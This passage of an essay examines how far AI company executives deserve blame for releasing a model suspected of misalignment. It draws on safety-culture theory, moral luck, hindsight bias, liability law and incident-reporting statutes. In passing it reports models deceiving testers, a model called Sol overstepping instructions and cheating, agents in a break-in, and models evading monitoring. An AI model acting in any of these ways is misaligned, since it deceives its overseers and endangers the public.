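In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) writes that a culture without blame is neither feasible nor desirable, although he estimates that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. He proposes a series of questions for identifying the rest, including Neil Johnston's substitution test.

| Reason's question | When it points toward blame | Applied to an executive who approves a release |
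|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend the act and its consequences? | They intended both, as in sabotage | The executive intends the release but hardly ever the harm |
| Had they taken unauthorized drugs or alcohol? | They had, with no medical reason | Rarely relevant |
| Did they knowingly break safe operating procedures? | They did, and the procedures were workable and correct | The company writes many of the procedures and can change them |
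| Would a comparable person have done the same? | Probably not, and poor training or selection does not explain why | Rival executives may well have done the same |
| Do they have a history of unsafe acts? | Reason treats this as grounds for retraining more than for blame | Earlier risky releases may look like successes |

Dekker objects that these questions raise further questions without settling who is to blame. Calling a departure from procedure a "violation", for example, already assumes that the rule was right and the worker was wrong. With executives, the more serious problem is that a departure from procedure may not count as a violation at all. A pilot can't rewrite a checklist during a flight, but a chief executive may be able to approve an exception to a testing rule, and then nobody has broken it. Investigators will then find few broken rules and have to rely mostly on the substitution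 test.

Reason also explains two legal ideas that his questions rely on, negligence and recklessness. People are negligent if they cause harm that a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided, and reckless if they deliberately take an unjustifiable risk. He quotes the legal scholars Smith and Hogan, who observe that airline operators, surgeons and circus promoters all know their work might kill someone. We call such people reckless only if the risk was unjustified, which depends on how likely the harm was and how much the activity was worth. So judging whether a release was reckless requires first considering whether it was justified.

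### Marx's three categories

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into medicine, sorts conduct differently. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he distinguishes three kinds:

- **Human error** is inadvertent, such as driving faster than you meant to.
- **At-risk behavior** is taking a shortcut that increases the risk, usually because the person has come to think it is acceptable. Marx's examples include a nurse who skips one of two identity checks because she knows the patient. He recommends coaching for the person and changes to the system.
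- **Reckless behavior** is choosing to put other people in harm's way, as a drunk driver does. Marx thinks punishment is appropriate for this.

The categories have changed over time. Marx's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) discussed four kinds of conduct: human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. Institutions also apply the categories unevenly. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key* reports that hospital leaders may define these three kinds correctly while their disciplinary procedures remain unjust.

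Few releases would count as human error, though publishing the wrong version of a model by mistake would. Most of the difficult cases fall between at-risk and reckless behavior. Executives who have approved several slightly faulty models without harm may no longer see the risk, and their approvals resemble the nurse's shortcut. Executives who read that a model deceived its testers, understood what that could mean and released it to catch up with a rival are much closer to the drunk driver, who also doesn't think he is choosing to hurt anyone.

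Marx says that the local culture ultimately decides what counts as reckless. Everyone would call it reckless for a surgeon to operate without scrubbing in. But the same surgeon may clean his hands only about half the time between patients on the ward, and nobody objects because that is normal there. If AI companies' own culture sets the standard, a risk they all take counts as at-risk behavior at worst. Marx presents this as a description of how organizations work, which is a poor reason for outsiders to accept the industry's standard.

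### Ignorance

"We didn't know" is a strong excuse when people had no way of finding out, but philosophers disagree about whether it excuses people who could have found out. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. A recent issue of his medical journal had explained the danger, but he had not read it. Smith separates his earlier failure to read the journal from the later act done in ignorance, and asks whether blame for the first carries over to the second. In an AI company, the earlier failure might be a decision not to run a test, and the later act would be releasing the model.

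Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that people who act in ignorance deserve blame only if their ignorance is their own fault, which means that it came from something they did wrong earlier. But they may not have known then that they were doing anything wrong, so the same condition applies to that earlier act. The chain ends only at a moment when they knew that something was wrong and did it anyway. Rosen thinks such moments are so hard to identify that we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

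The chain of decisions behind a release can be long in a large company. An executive approves a model because a two-page summary left out a troubling test result. The executive read only the summary because earlier summaries had been good enough, and never asked how staff wrote them because nobody had complained. Nobody in the chain does something they believe is wrong at the time.

William FitzPatrick replied to Rosen in 2008 that people can also be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, overconfidence or self-indulgence, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. His example is Mr. Potter, the hard-hearted businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely sees nothing wrong with how he treats people but has had plenty of chances to reconsider.

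FitzPatrick has the better argument about executives, because finding out about serious risks is part of their job. On Rosen's view, executives who never question themselves would be the safest from blame. Rosen's argument is still a useful check on hindsight, because it discourages investigators from inferring fault from the harm. They would need to find a specific opportunity the executive passed up, such as a tester's offer to run another experiment.

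Executives who release a model suspected of misalignment also know more than this excuse allows. In one of Reason's examples, a man picks up a gun that he believes is unloaded, points it at someone and pulls the trigger. He was negligent if any reasonable person would have realized that it might be loaded. If a friend had just told him that it might be, he would have taken a deliberate risk, and being unsure would be no defense. Similarly, executives who have evidence that a model might be misaligned know the fact that matters most, even if they don't know whether it is.

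Ignorance can still reduce the blame on people who release a model if they had good grounds for thinking the danger was small. OpenAI could cite its outside testers' results in defense of releasing Sol, even if some critics found those results less reassuring.

### Pressure

Pressure excuses people when it leaves them little choice. Dekker writes that some organizations give workers too little authority to decide on a course of action, then hold them responsible for the consequences. He calls this unfair, and adds that managers may face similar conflicts. A junior product manager who has to ship a model by Friday or lose their job has this excuse to some extent, but the chief executive who set the deadline does not.

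The source of the pressure affects how much it excuses a decision, as with other things that impair judgment. Reason describes a co-pilot who misheard an instruction during a descent toward Nairobi in 1975 and set the autopilot for an altitude below the airfield. The captain saw the ground in time to avoid a crash. The co-pilot was drowsy from unauthorized medicine he was taking for a tapeworm. Reason thinks he was at fault, but less so than if he had taken drugs for fun. An investigator could likewise ask why a company was in such a hurry. If the deadline came from a promise the chief executive made to investors, it is a weak excuse, because the chief executive chose to make that promise.

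Some of the pressure to release a model comes from outside the company. No single AI company created the race, and one that falls far behind may have to dismiss staff or close. But the threat is usually financial. We would excuse a bank clerk who opened the safe at gunpoint, but not one who did it to keep a bonus. Executives who cite the race as an excuse also have to show that they tried to reduce the pressure. One who supported industry-wide limits, and delayed models when the company could afford to, has a better excuse than one who lobbied against any limit and then said that the race left no choice.

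### Good intentions

An executive may sincerely want to cure diseases or keep powerful AI out of the hands of dictators. Offering this as a defense is mainly a justification, a claim that the good outweighs the risk. Most of us would also judge an executive more harshly for taking the same risk only to earn a bonus. But good intentions do not settle whether the executive was entitled to take the risk on other people's behalf.

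Marx compares medicine to baseball in the PSNet interview. If a player slides into second base and accidentally breaks the second baseman's ankle, the injured player bears the cost, because everyone who plays accepts some risk of injury. If the slide was reckless, the injured player can demand compensation. A passerby outside the stadium, however, has not agreed to play. Customers who read in OpenAI's system card that Sol sometimes overstepped its instructions had some warning and could decide whether to use it, but people whose computers a misaligned model attacks have had no such choice.

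No executive can get consent from everyone a release puts at risk, and a rule requiring such consent would also prohibit driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. But most people use the roads and impose roughly similar risks on each other, and elected governments set the speed limits. A few AI companies could impose a risk of catastrophe on billions of people who did not choose the limits on that risk and might gain little from the model.

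Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, an expected loss of 100 lives. The chief executive believes that releasing it will speed up medical research enough to save 500. Even if the calculation is right, most of the people who would die are not the patients who would be saved, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. The executive also chose both figures and stands to profit from the release. A well-meaning executive would want someone without that interest to check the estimate, and refusing such a check would weaken the executive's claim to good intentions.

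### "A rival would have done it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He observed that most people would probably not take it very seriously in particular cases. Yet the argument is very hard to refute, especially for anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly or entirely on their consequences.

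Glover's best-known example concerns a different argument, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover answers that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. The same answer applies when several AI companies each add a small risk and call it negligible.

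The argument from replacement is harder to answer, but it depends on the replacement being complete. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2021), course notes on Glover, explains his idea of spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference does make one, for example by influencing what other people do. A company that holds a model back may make it easier for the next company to do so. Fairness may matter too. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, but the notes suggest that failing to do your part can be unfair even when it makes no extra work for the others.

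Executives who use this argument may also discount the harm but not the benefit. In the earlier invented example of a race, the company counted only a tenth of the expected harm, or 200 million dollars, because there was a 90 percent chance that its rival would ship anyway. But it counted all 500 million dollars of the model's benefit. If the rival's model would have served customers just as well, the company should have counted only a tenth of the benefit too, or 50 million dollars. That is less than the 200 million dollars of expected harm, so the company should have held the model back. The argument probably appeals to companies because a rival's release would not replace their own revenue.

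A cautious company can make a stronger version of the argument, as can George, a chemist in a story by Bernard Williams. George could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, although he opposes such work. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. If only consequences mattered, George should accept. Williams thinks this answer overlooks the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. Glover calls a similar idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who urged people not to let lies into the world through their own actions, even if lies prevailed.

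People who reject that principle could still ask what George did after he took the job. He accepted it because he would do less harm than the other chemist, so he would have no defense if he then worked just as eagerly. Likewise, if a company joins the race because it is more careful than its rivals, that is a reason to be careful with each model, and the company can't use it to excuse releasing a model that it would have criticized a rival for releasing.

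### The substitution test in a race

The substitution test works well for some accidents. On February 1, 1991, Robin Lee Wascher, an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting. The collision killed 35 people. *Accountability Sinks*, a 250bpm blog post on how organizations avoid responsibility, recounts that nobody punished her. She had told her supervisors what she thought had happened, and her colleagues told reporters that the same thing could have happened to any of them. Firing her would not have made the next landing safer, but a second ground radar or fewer side duties for controllers might have.

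Wascher was trying to prevent the kind of collision that occurred. Her colleagues' admission that they might have made the same mistake showed that care and skill were not enough to prevent it. Rival executives who say they would have released the same model show only that they would have accepted the same risk. If every competitor would have released it, they all pass the test, however high the chance of disaster was. The electrical-equipment executives who fixed prices could have passed too, since they all considered it ordinary practice.

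The result is still useful for prevention because it points to the situation all the executives share, which governments or the companies together would have to change. But it does not show whether the risk was acceptable. Johnston, whom Reason quotes, concluded that blaming a person who passes the test would only obscure faults in the system and blame "one of the victims". That description fits Wascher much better than it fits an executive whose company helped create the race and profits from it.

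The choice of comparison group can also decide the result. The people who lead AI companies were willing to build and sell powerful models, and colleagues who thought the risks too high may have left. The remaining executives may therefore accept more risk than other competent people would. An investigator could also ask competent people from other dangerous industries, such as managers of nuclear plants, who understand risk but gain nothing from the release.

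Vietnam Airlines' summary of Reason's tests puts a "foresight test" before the substitution test. An investigator asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average worker would recognize as making a dangerous error more likely. This test works better than the substitution test when developers are racing, because it depends on what peers would recognize, not on what they would do. Rivals who all saw a danger and went ahead anyway would all fail. Executives who have publicly warned that the industry is moving too fast would find it hard to claim that they could not see the danger.

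### Moral luck

Releasing a dangerous model may do no harm. In 1976 Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams published a pair of papers, both titled *Moral Luck*, on why results matter so much to how we judge people. One of Nagel's examples is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for a death. If no child appears, he has only slight carelessness to blame himself for, although he did exactly the same thing. Nagel thought we believe both that people are answerable only for what they control and that the driver who kills is guilty of something worse. He thought neither belief would be easy to give up.

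Marx told PSNet that organizations should hold people accountable for the risks they choose to take and not for the outcome, so a reckless person should face the same response whether or not anyone was hurt. He said that some Minnesota hospitals had instead followed a rule of "no harm, no foul". They looked for someone to blame when a patient was harmed, but tended to ignore the same conduct when no one was. Reason agrees that an act can succeed and still be negligent or reckless.

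If executives deserve blame for the gamble itself, one who got lucky deserves as much as one whose identical gamble ended in disaster, as with the 30 flagged releases in the earlier example. A critic who thinks a release was reckless therefore has to be willing to say so even while the model is working well.

The results do change what the executives owe. Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he did not. The executive whose model caused the disaster likewise owes the victims an apology, a full account of what happened and help repairing the damage. The lucky executive has no victims to compensate, but still owes the public an honest account of the risk.

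Nagel also thought people are lucky or unlucky in the situations they face. A man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. We do not punish people for what they would have done, so rivals who would have released the same model are not to blame for that release. But their willingness to release it does not reflect well on them or on the executive who did. When everybody passes the substitution test, that may mean more people deserve criticism.

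### Whether the new view should excuse executives

The best argument for excusing people is that blame discourages them from reporting problems, and safety depends on those reports. Dekker cites a 50 percent fall in incident reports after prosecutors charged Dutch air traffic controllers over a near-miss. In New Zealand, pilots began disabling their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors gained access to a recording from a 1995 crash. Promising not to punish people also seems to increase reporting. Reason reports that British Airways promised not to discipline staff for reporting incidents, except in rare cases, and safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Over two of those years, reports that the airline rated severe or high risk fell by two thirds.

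These figures support protecting people who report, but British Airways made other changes too, so they don't prove that this protection prevents accidents. In a Swedish study that Reason describes, a new reporting scheme led workers to make more suggestions but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. Lupton and Sarwar (2021), in *Blame at Work*, interviewed 27 employees in Britain about blame and wrote that, to their knowledge, researchers had not yet established whether no-blame policies are effective.

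AI companies depend on candor too. The testers who doubted the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the OpenAI staff who told METR that Sol was cheating, gave information that outsiders would otherwise lack. If lawyers treat every frank sentence in a system card as an admission of fault, companies may write fewer of them. Executives might prefer not to run a test if a bad result would make them look reckless. The risk of losing this information is the strongest reason to be lenient toward executives, since much of what the public knows about misaligned models comes from their companies.

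But the evidence about reporting comes from pilots and controllers, who report what they see, while executives mostly receive reports and decide what to do about them. A policy that protects testers who raise concerns does not have to protect the executives who dismiss those concerns. Testers may also become less willing to speak up if they see managers ignore them without consequences. Reason similarly argues that front-line workers' morale suffers when known rule-breakers go unpunished.

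Even schemes that protect people who report errors have limits. According to Reason, US aviation authorities waived penalties for pilots who reported a violation only if it was inadvertent and involved no accident or crime. British Airways kept the right to discipline anyone who took a risk that no reasonably prudent employee would have taken. SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto*, which addresses managers as well as front-line staff, does not protect gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing. A deliberate release that exposed the public to a serious and unjustified risk would fall outside most of these protections.

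The best argument against excusing executives is that nobody may be left to answer for the decision. 250bpm takes the term "accountability sink" from the writer Dan Davies, for a formal process that replaces human judgment so that nobody seems responsible for the result. In 1999 airport staff in Amsterdam shredded 440 ground squirrels because the animals had arrived without import papers. The government had ordered it, and the airline KLM said afterward that the staff had acted "formally correctly". A release process can work the same way. Testers report a fault, a committee notes that it is within the limits, and the chief executive relies on the committee. If investigators excuse each person because the process explains their part, they also excuse the people who designed the process and could have changed it.

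These arguments support excusing front-line staff for much of what they do, and executives for much less. An explanation excuses executives when it shows that they had good grounds for a mistaken belief, as they might if staff concealed a test result from them, or that they had no reasonable alternative. Executives who had read credible evidence of misalignment and could have waited for another test usually have neither excuse. Competition and good intentions may make their conduct less blameworthy than greed or indifference would, without excusing it.

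The executives may not need an excuse, because the release may have been justified. Even Mowshowitz, who criticized Sol's conduct, accepted its release. The case for releasing such a model depends on how large the remaining risk was, who would bear it and what would have been lost by delaying. If those reasons were good enough, the executives did nothing wrong and can defend the decision openly. If the reasons weren't good enough, the most useful response may still be the forward-looking accountability that Dekker recommends, in which the executives have to explain the decision and change how the company makes the next one. Punishing them as well is easier to defend if they hid evidence or took the same unjustified risk again.

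## How can an AI catastrophe be judged without hindsight bias?

Whether a release was justified depends partly on how large the risk looked beforehand, and people who know that a catastrophe followed tend to overestimate that risk. Telling jurors to beware of hindsight barely helped in the flood experiment, so courts and investigators need procedures that don't rely on people ignoring the outcome. Some procedures separate the search for causes from the assignment of blame, some keep reviewers and juries from learning about the harm too early, and others set the standard before the release. Most of them work only if someone recorded, before anything went wrong, what the company knew and expected.

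### Investigations that do not assign blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. Under its *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (ICAO, 2015) adds that any legal proceedings over blame must be separate from the investigation.

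Even under this arrangement, air-accident investigators know that the plane crashed and may exaggerate how foreseeable the crash was. That error does less harm in a recommendation, which might waste money on an unnecessary sensor, than in a verdict, which can ruin someone. Witnesses also have less to fear from an investigator who cannot punish them. Evidence from schemes like the one at British Airways suggests that people speak more freely, but not that anyone judges them more fairly afterward.

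After an AI catastrophe, one body could investigate why the company released the model and recommend changes, while a court or regulator decided who was to blame. The court would still need to guard against hindsight bias.

### Reviewers who do not know the outcome

A court could find competent reviewers who have not heard about the catastrophe, give them the test results, memos and deadlines that the executives had, and ask whether they would have approved the release. Because the reviewers would not know the outcome, it could not influence their judgment.

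The answers would show how much competent people disagree about a release. If a quarter of blind reviewers would have delayed it, about the share of planners who chose the precaution in the flood experiment, then competent people disagreed about whether to go ahead. If nine in ten would have delayed it, hindsight cannot explain the criticism.

Finding such reviewers after a catastrophe would be hard, because everyone would have heard of it. Investigators could remove the names and mix the file with files from releases that went well, but reviewers might still recognize a famous model. The people who assemble the file also know the outcome, and may include every alarming memo and leave out the dull ones.

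A company could avoid both problems by holding the review before the release. A panel would read what the executives read, write down whether it would approve and how likely it considered serious harm, and give the sealed answer to an outsider. If a disaster followed, investigators could open the answer. The panel might still share the industry's optimism, so it should include people from other dangerous industries. The evidence for blind review comes from experiments on hindsight bias, not from trials of panels like this one, so nobody can say how well it would work in a company.

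### Trials that decide fault first

Courts can also split a trial in two, a practice called bifurcation and described in The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants. In an ordinary trial, jurors hear about the defendant's conduct and the victim's injuries together, and research by Horowitz and Bordens (1990) suggests that evidence about the injuries often helps the victim win on the question of fault. In a split trial, jurors hear about the conduct first and learn the extent of the harm only if they find the defendant liable.

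A split trial, in which jurors decide liability before hearing how severe the harm was, would reduce the bias that Caplan and colleagues found in anesthesiologists, who rated the same care worse when the injury was permanent. It would do less about hindsight bias, because jurors can infer from the lawsuit that an accident happened. After an AI catastrophe, they would already know the scale of the harm too.

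*Compensating Plaintiffs and Punishing Defendants*, a study with mock jurors, tested a different split and found that deciding compensation and punitive damages in separate phases unexpectedly raised the punitive awards. Splitting a trial is also not always allowed. According to the Wisconsin State Law Library, courts in that state must, with limited exceptions, try liability and damages for a single claim together before the same jury.

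A law review article, *Hindsight Bias & Tort Liability* (1999), recommends first testing fairly even-handed reforms, such as split trials, unanimous verdicts and letting jurors take notes and ask questions. It advises lawmakers to wait for better evidence before adopting reforms that mainly help defendants, such as deferring to an industry's customs. That advice makes sense for cases against AI companies, because a custom that every competitor follows may still be too risky.

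### What the law asks

Several legal standards already direct judges to the time of the decision.

| Standard | Question for the court | How hindsight can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Would a reasonable company have taken a precaution that this one skipped? | The accident makes the risk seem larger |
| Recklessness | Did the defendant know of a serious risk and take it without justification? | The court infers from the harm that the defendant must have known |
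| Business judgment rule | Did the directors inform themselves and act in good faith, without a personal interest? | The preparation looks careless because the decision failed |

The business judgment rule gives decision-makers the most protection. American courts presume that directors who meet its conditions acted properly, and do not judge for themselves whether the decision was wise. Judges have defended the rule partly by arguing that a lawsuit years later is a poor way to evaluate a business decision.

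But the rule mainly protects directors against claims by or on behalf of their own company's shareholders. People injured by a product can still sue the company for negligence. Directors also lose protection if they were grossly careless in informing themselves, or if they failed to oversee a serious risk at all. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders pursue a claim that Boeing's directors had set up no proper way to monitor aircraft safety. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they received no reports of a model's misalignment because they had never asked for any.

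### What a delay is worth

Suppose a company can release a model now or spend $200 million to delay it for more tests. Its staff estimate a 0.1 percent chance that the model will cause $50 billion in harm, and the tests would find the fault if there is one. The expected harm is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million. Under Judge Learned Hand's rule, releasing the model is not negligent, because the delay costs four times the expected harm it would prevent.

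The model then causes the harm. Jurors who know this estimate that the chance of harm before release was 2 percent, which makes the expected harm a billion dollars. Delaying the release now seems to have been worth five times its cost, so the jurors find the company negligent, even though its decision and the evidence it had are unchanged.

| Estimated chance of harm | Expected harm | Compared with a $200 million delay |
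|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the company's estimate) | $50 million | Delay not worthwhile |
| 0.2% | $100 million | Delay not worthwhile |
| 0.4% | $200 million | Equal |
| 2% (the jurors' estimate) | $1 billion | Delay worthwhile |

The verdict on the release changes when the estimated probability of catastrophe reaches 0.4 percent. In Fischhoff's experiments, telling people that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Doubling an estimate of 0.1 percent would not reverse the verdict, but quadrupling it would, and Fischhoff found larger effects for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. A court could reduce hindsight bias by asking jurors to work out the break-even probability first, and then to say which evidence from before the release supported a higher figure.

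Hindsight can also affect jurors' estimates of how large a loss the company should have expected. If the disaster costs 500 billion dollars, jurors may use that figure, even though the company could reasonably have expected a loss of 50 billion.

Reviewers should also examine the company's estimate. Suppose the staff trusted their 0.1 percent figure but accepted a 1 in 20 chance that their tests had missed something and the real risk was 10 percent. The combined estimate is 0.95 × 0.1 percent plus 0.05 × 10 percent, or about 0.6 percent. The expected harm is then almost 300 million dollars, and the company should have waited. Reviewers can reach that conclusion without knowing the outcome. For a suspected-misaligned model, doubts about the tests are often a large part of what the executives know, so an estimate that omits them is too low.

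These sums assume that the extra tests would find every such fault. If they would find only half, a delay saves half as much, and the break-even point rises to 0.8 percent.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The calculation assumes that people can recover from a disaster. If companies make 100 releases like this one, the expected harm totals 5 billion dollars and the delays they avoid would have cost 20 billion, so a society that survives the occasional disaster ends up better off.

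If the disaster were human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, people would be dead or unable to use those savings freely. At a 0.1 percent risk per release, the chance of at least one such disaster in 100 releases is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Later successes could not make up for it, and the company could not compensate the victims. A delay ends after a few weeks or months, and the company learns something in the meantime.

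At the company's estimate of a 0.1 percent risk, a delay is worthwhile if the harm would exceed 200 billion dollars. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, somewhat less than American regulators assume, 20,000 deaths would reach that figure. A catastrophe that killed millions would far exceed it, so the company would have been wrong to release the model even by its own estimate.

However, it is impossible to avoid every conceivable irreversible harm. Someone can always imagine a tiny chance that a product will end the world, and delays can also lead to deaths. It is more workable to set a maximum acceptable probability for such harms and require the company to show that its model is below it. But current tests can't show that a model's risk is below, say, one in a million, so a strict limit may mean that a capable model can't be released if its developer suspects it is misaligned, at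 least until the evidence improves.

### Limits fixed in advance

If a limit was fixed before the release, investigators can check whether a test result exceeded it and whether the company released the model anyway. They don't need to imagine how large the risk seemed at the time.

Fixed limits would also counter the gradual drift that Vaughan found at NASA, if nobody moves them. They can still be wrong, like Ford's recall criteria, which made rare but fatal fires easy to overlook. Limits for AI models may be easier to write for hacking ability, which testers can demonstrate, than for misalignment, which a model might conceal.

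The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenues above 500 million dollars to publish a safety framework from January 2028, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The state does not set these thresholds. A company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could raise a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterward.

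A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and up to 3 million for a later one. The delay in the example would cost 200 times the maximum penalty for a first violation. A published limit could still matter in a lawsuit, because victims' lawyers could cite it as evidence of what the company considered safe.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, would require that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is close to the calculation above and has the same weakness for irreversible harms, since a large enough promised benefit could offset almost any risk.

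Outside organizations licensed by the government would assess the largest developers. These assessors could lose their license if models they had verified proved not to be safe enough, unless they had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix. Regulators might make that judgment only after a disaster, when hindsight would distort it. But the exception would give assessors a strong reason to put their doubts in writing beforehand.

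### What AI records can prove

Every procedure described so far needs evidence that dates from before the harm.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System card | That the company knew of the faults listed | What staff knew and the company left out |
| Risk report | How dangerous the company thought the model was | Whether the estimate was honest or well founded |
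| Outside evaluation | What testers found with the access they had | What they would have found with more |
| Audit | Whether the company followed its procedures | Whether the procedures were good enough |
| Logs and internal messages | What the model did, and who had received a warning | Why people gave the warning little weight |

A system card is better evidence that a company knew about a fault than that it didn't. Executives can hardly claim ignorance if the card reports that a model hid its conduct from testers, but staff may also have known about faults that the card omits. Investigators also need the version published on release day, since OpenAI revised the alignment section of Astra's card six days after the release.

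Investigators with different access to a model can reach different conclusions about the same incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an invented incident that three parties investigate. The model's developer can examine its inner workings, the firm that deployed it has partial access, and a regulator sees only the model's outputs. A regulator might, for example, blame the customer's instructions when the cause lay in training.

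Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* what an investigator would need, including logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident databases usually lack this material because companies contribute to them voluntarily and an agent's written reasoning may be sensitive.

Investigators can use logs of this kind to explain the model's behavior, but to judge executives they also need to establish what the people involved knew. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, recommend also preserving records of the organization, such as its assumptions about risk and how staff escalate concerns and approve decisions. A useful file would list who approved the release, what they had read, which alternatives they considered and who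 disagreed. Investigators who use Dekker's method could then reconstruct the decision without relying on what people remember after the disaster.

### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each also promised to form an internal safety team by the same date and to set minimum standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits.

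If a catastrophe happened early in 2027, the auditors might not have produced anything yet. How useful they are later will depend on whether they see the evidence behind a release or only the company's description of its procedures. Confirming that a committee met and signed a form shows little about whether it should have signed.

From 2028, Illinois law requires large developers to have a yearly audit by a firm with no financial interest in them, and they may not tie its fee to the results. Auditors must have access to unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and must report any material departure from the requirements along with the company's explanation. That explanation, written before anyone knows of any harm, would be unusually good evidence of why the departure made sense to the company at the time. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and may redact the version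 of the report it publishes.

### What companies must report

Sidhu and colleagues compare the main reporting rules. The Illinois act adds another when it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
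| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois's act | The same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition includes harm from a catastrophe, as well as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) if either causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only this last kind of incident must be reported even if no one has been harmed.

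The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, because nobody died and the damage was far below the billion dollars that counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in the required way. The FRONTIER Act would more plausibly cover such a case, because its definition includes any loss of control of a model, even without an injury. *Artificial Intelligence authority governance* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the bill as under deliberation since July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had yet reached the House floor.

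Even a broad definition can take years to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report. A Senate draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

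### Who would investigate

A report to a government agency is only the start of an investigation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that in Europe, companies must investigate serious incidents themselves, but the AI Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find. A separate code of practice calls for more structured reports from developers of general-purpose models.

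Researchers have proposed bodies closer to those in aviation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents and make safety recommendations. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving a government agency some access to a model's inner workings and the power to make all relevant companies improve their safeguards. The proposal covers only extreme threats to national security. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that the Aspen Policy Academy wrote for Utah.

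After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI investigated itself and asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze one week of it. An agency with its own legal powers could have extended the inquiry to the May and June warnings without the company's permission.

### Shielding developers who were not reckless

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a different bill from the act that Illinois passed, would have limited developers' liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least a billion dollars in damage. A developer would not have been liable if it had published and followed a safety protocol, had published a report on the model when it was released, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions would therefore not have been liable for negligence. OpenAI supported the bill, according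 to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

SB 3444 did not leave committee in the spring session. The last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page is from May 22, when the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee. In July the governor signed the Safety Measures Act, which states that it does not limit remedies under existing law. The Act gives victims no new right to sue.

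The shield offers some protection against hindsight bias. To judge recklessness, a court has to ask what the company actually knew, and dated documents can show that better than they can show what a reasonable company would have guessed. In the $200 million example, jurors could no longer hold the company liable just by raising the estimated probability from 0.1 percent to 2 percent.

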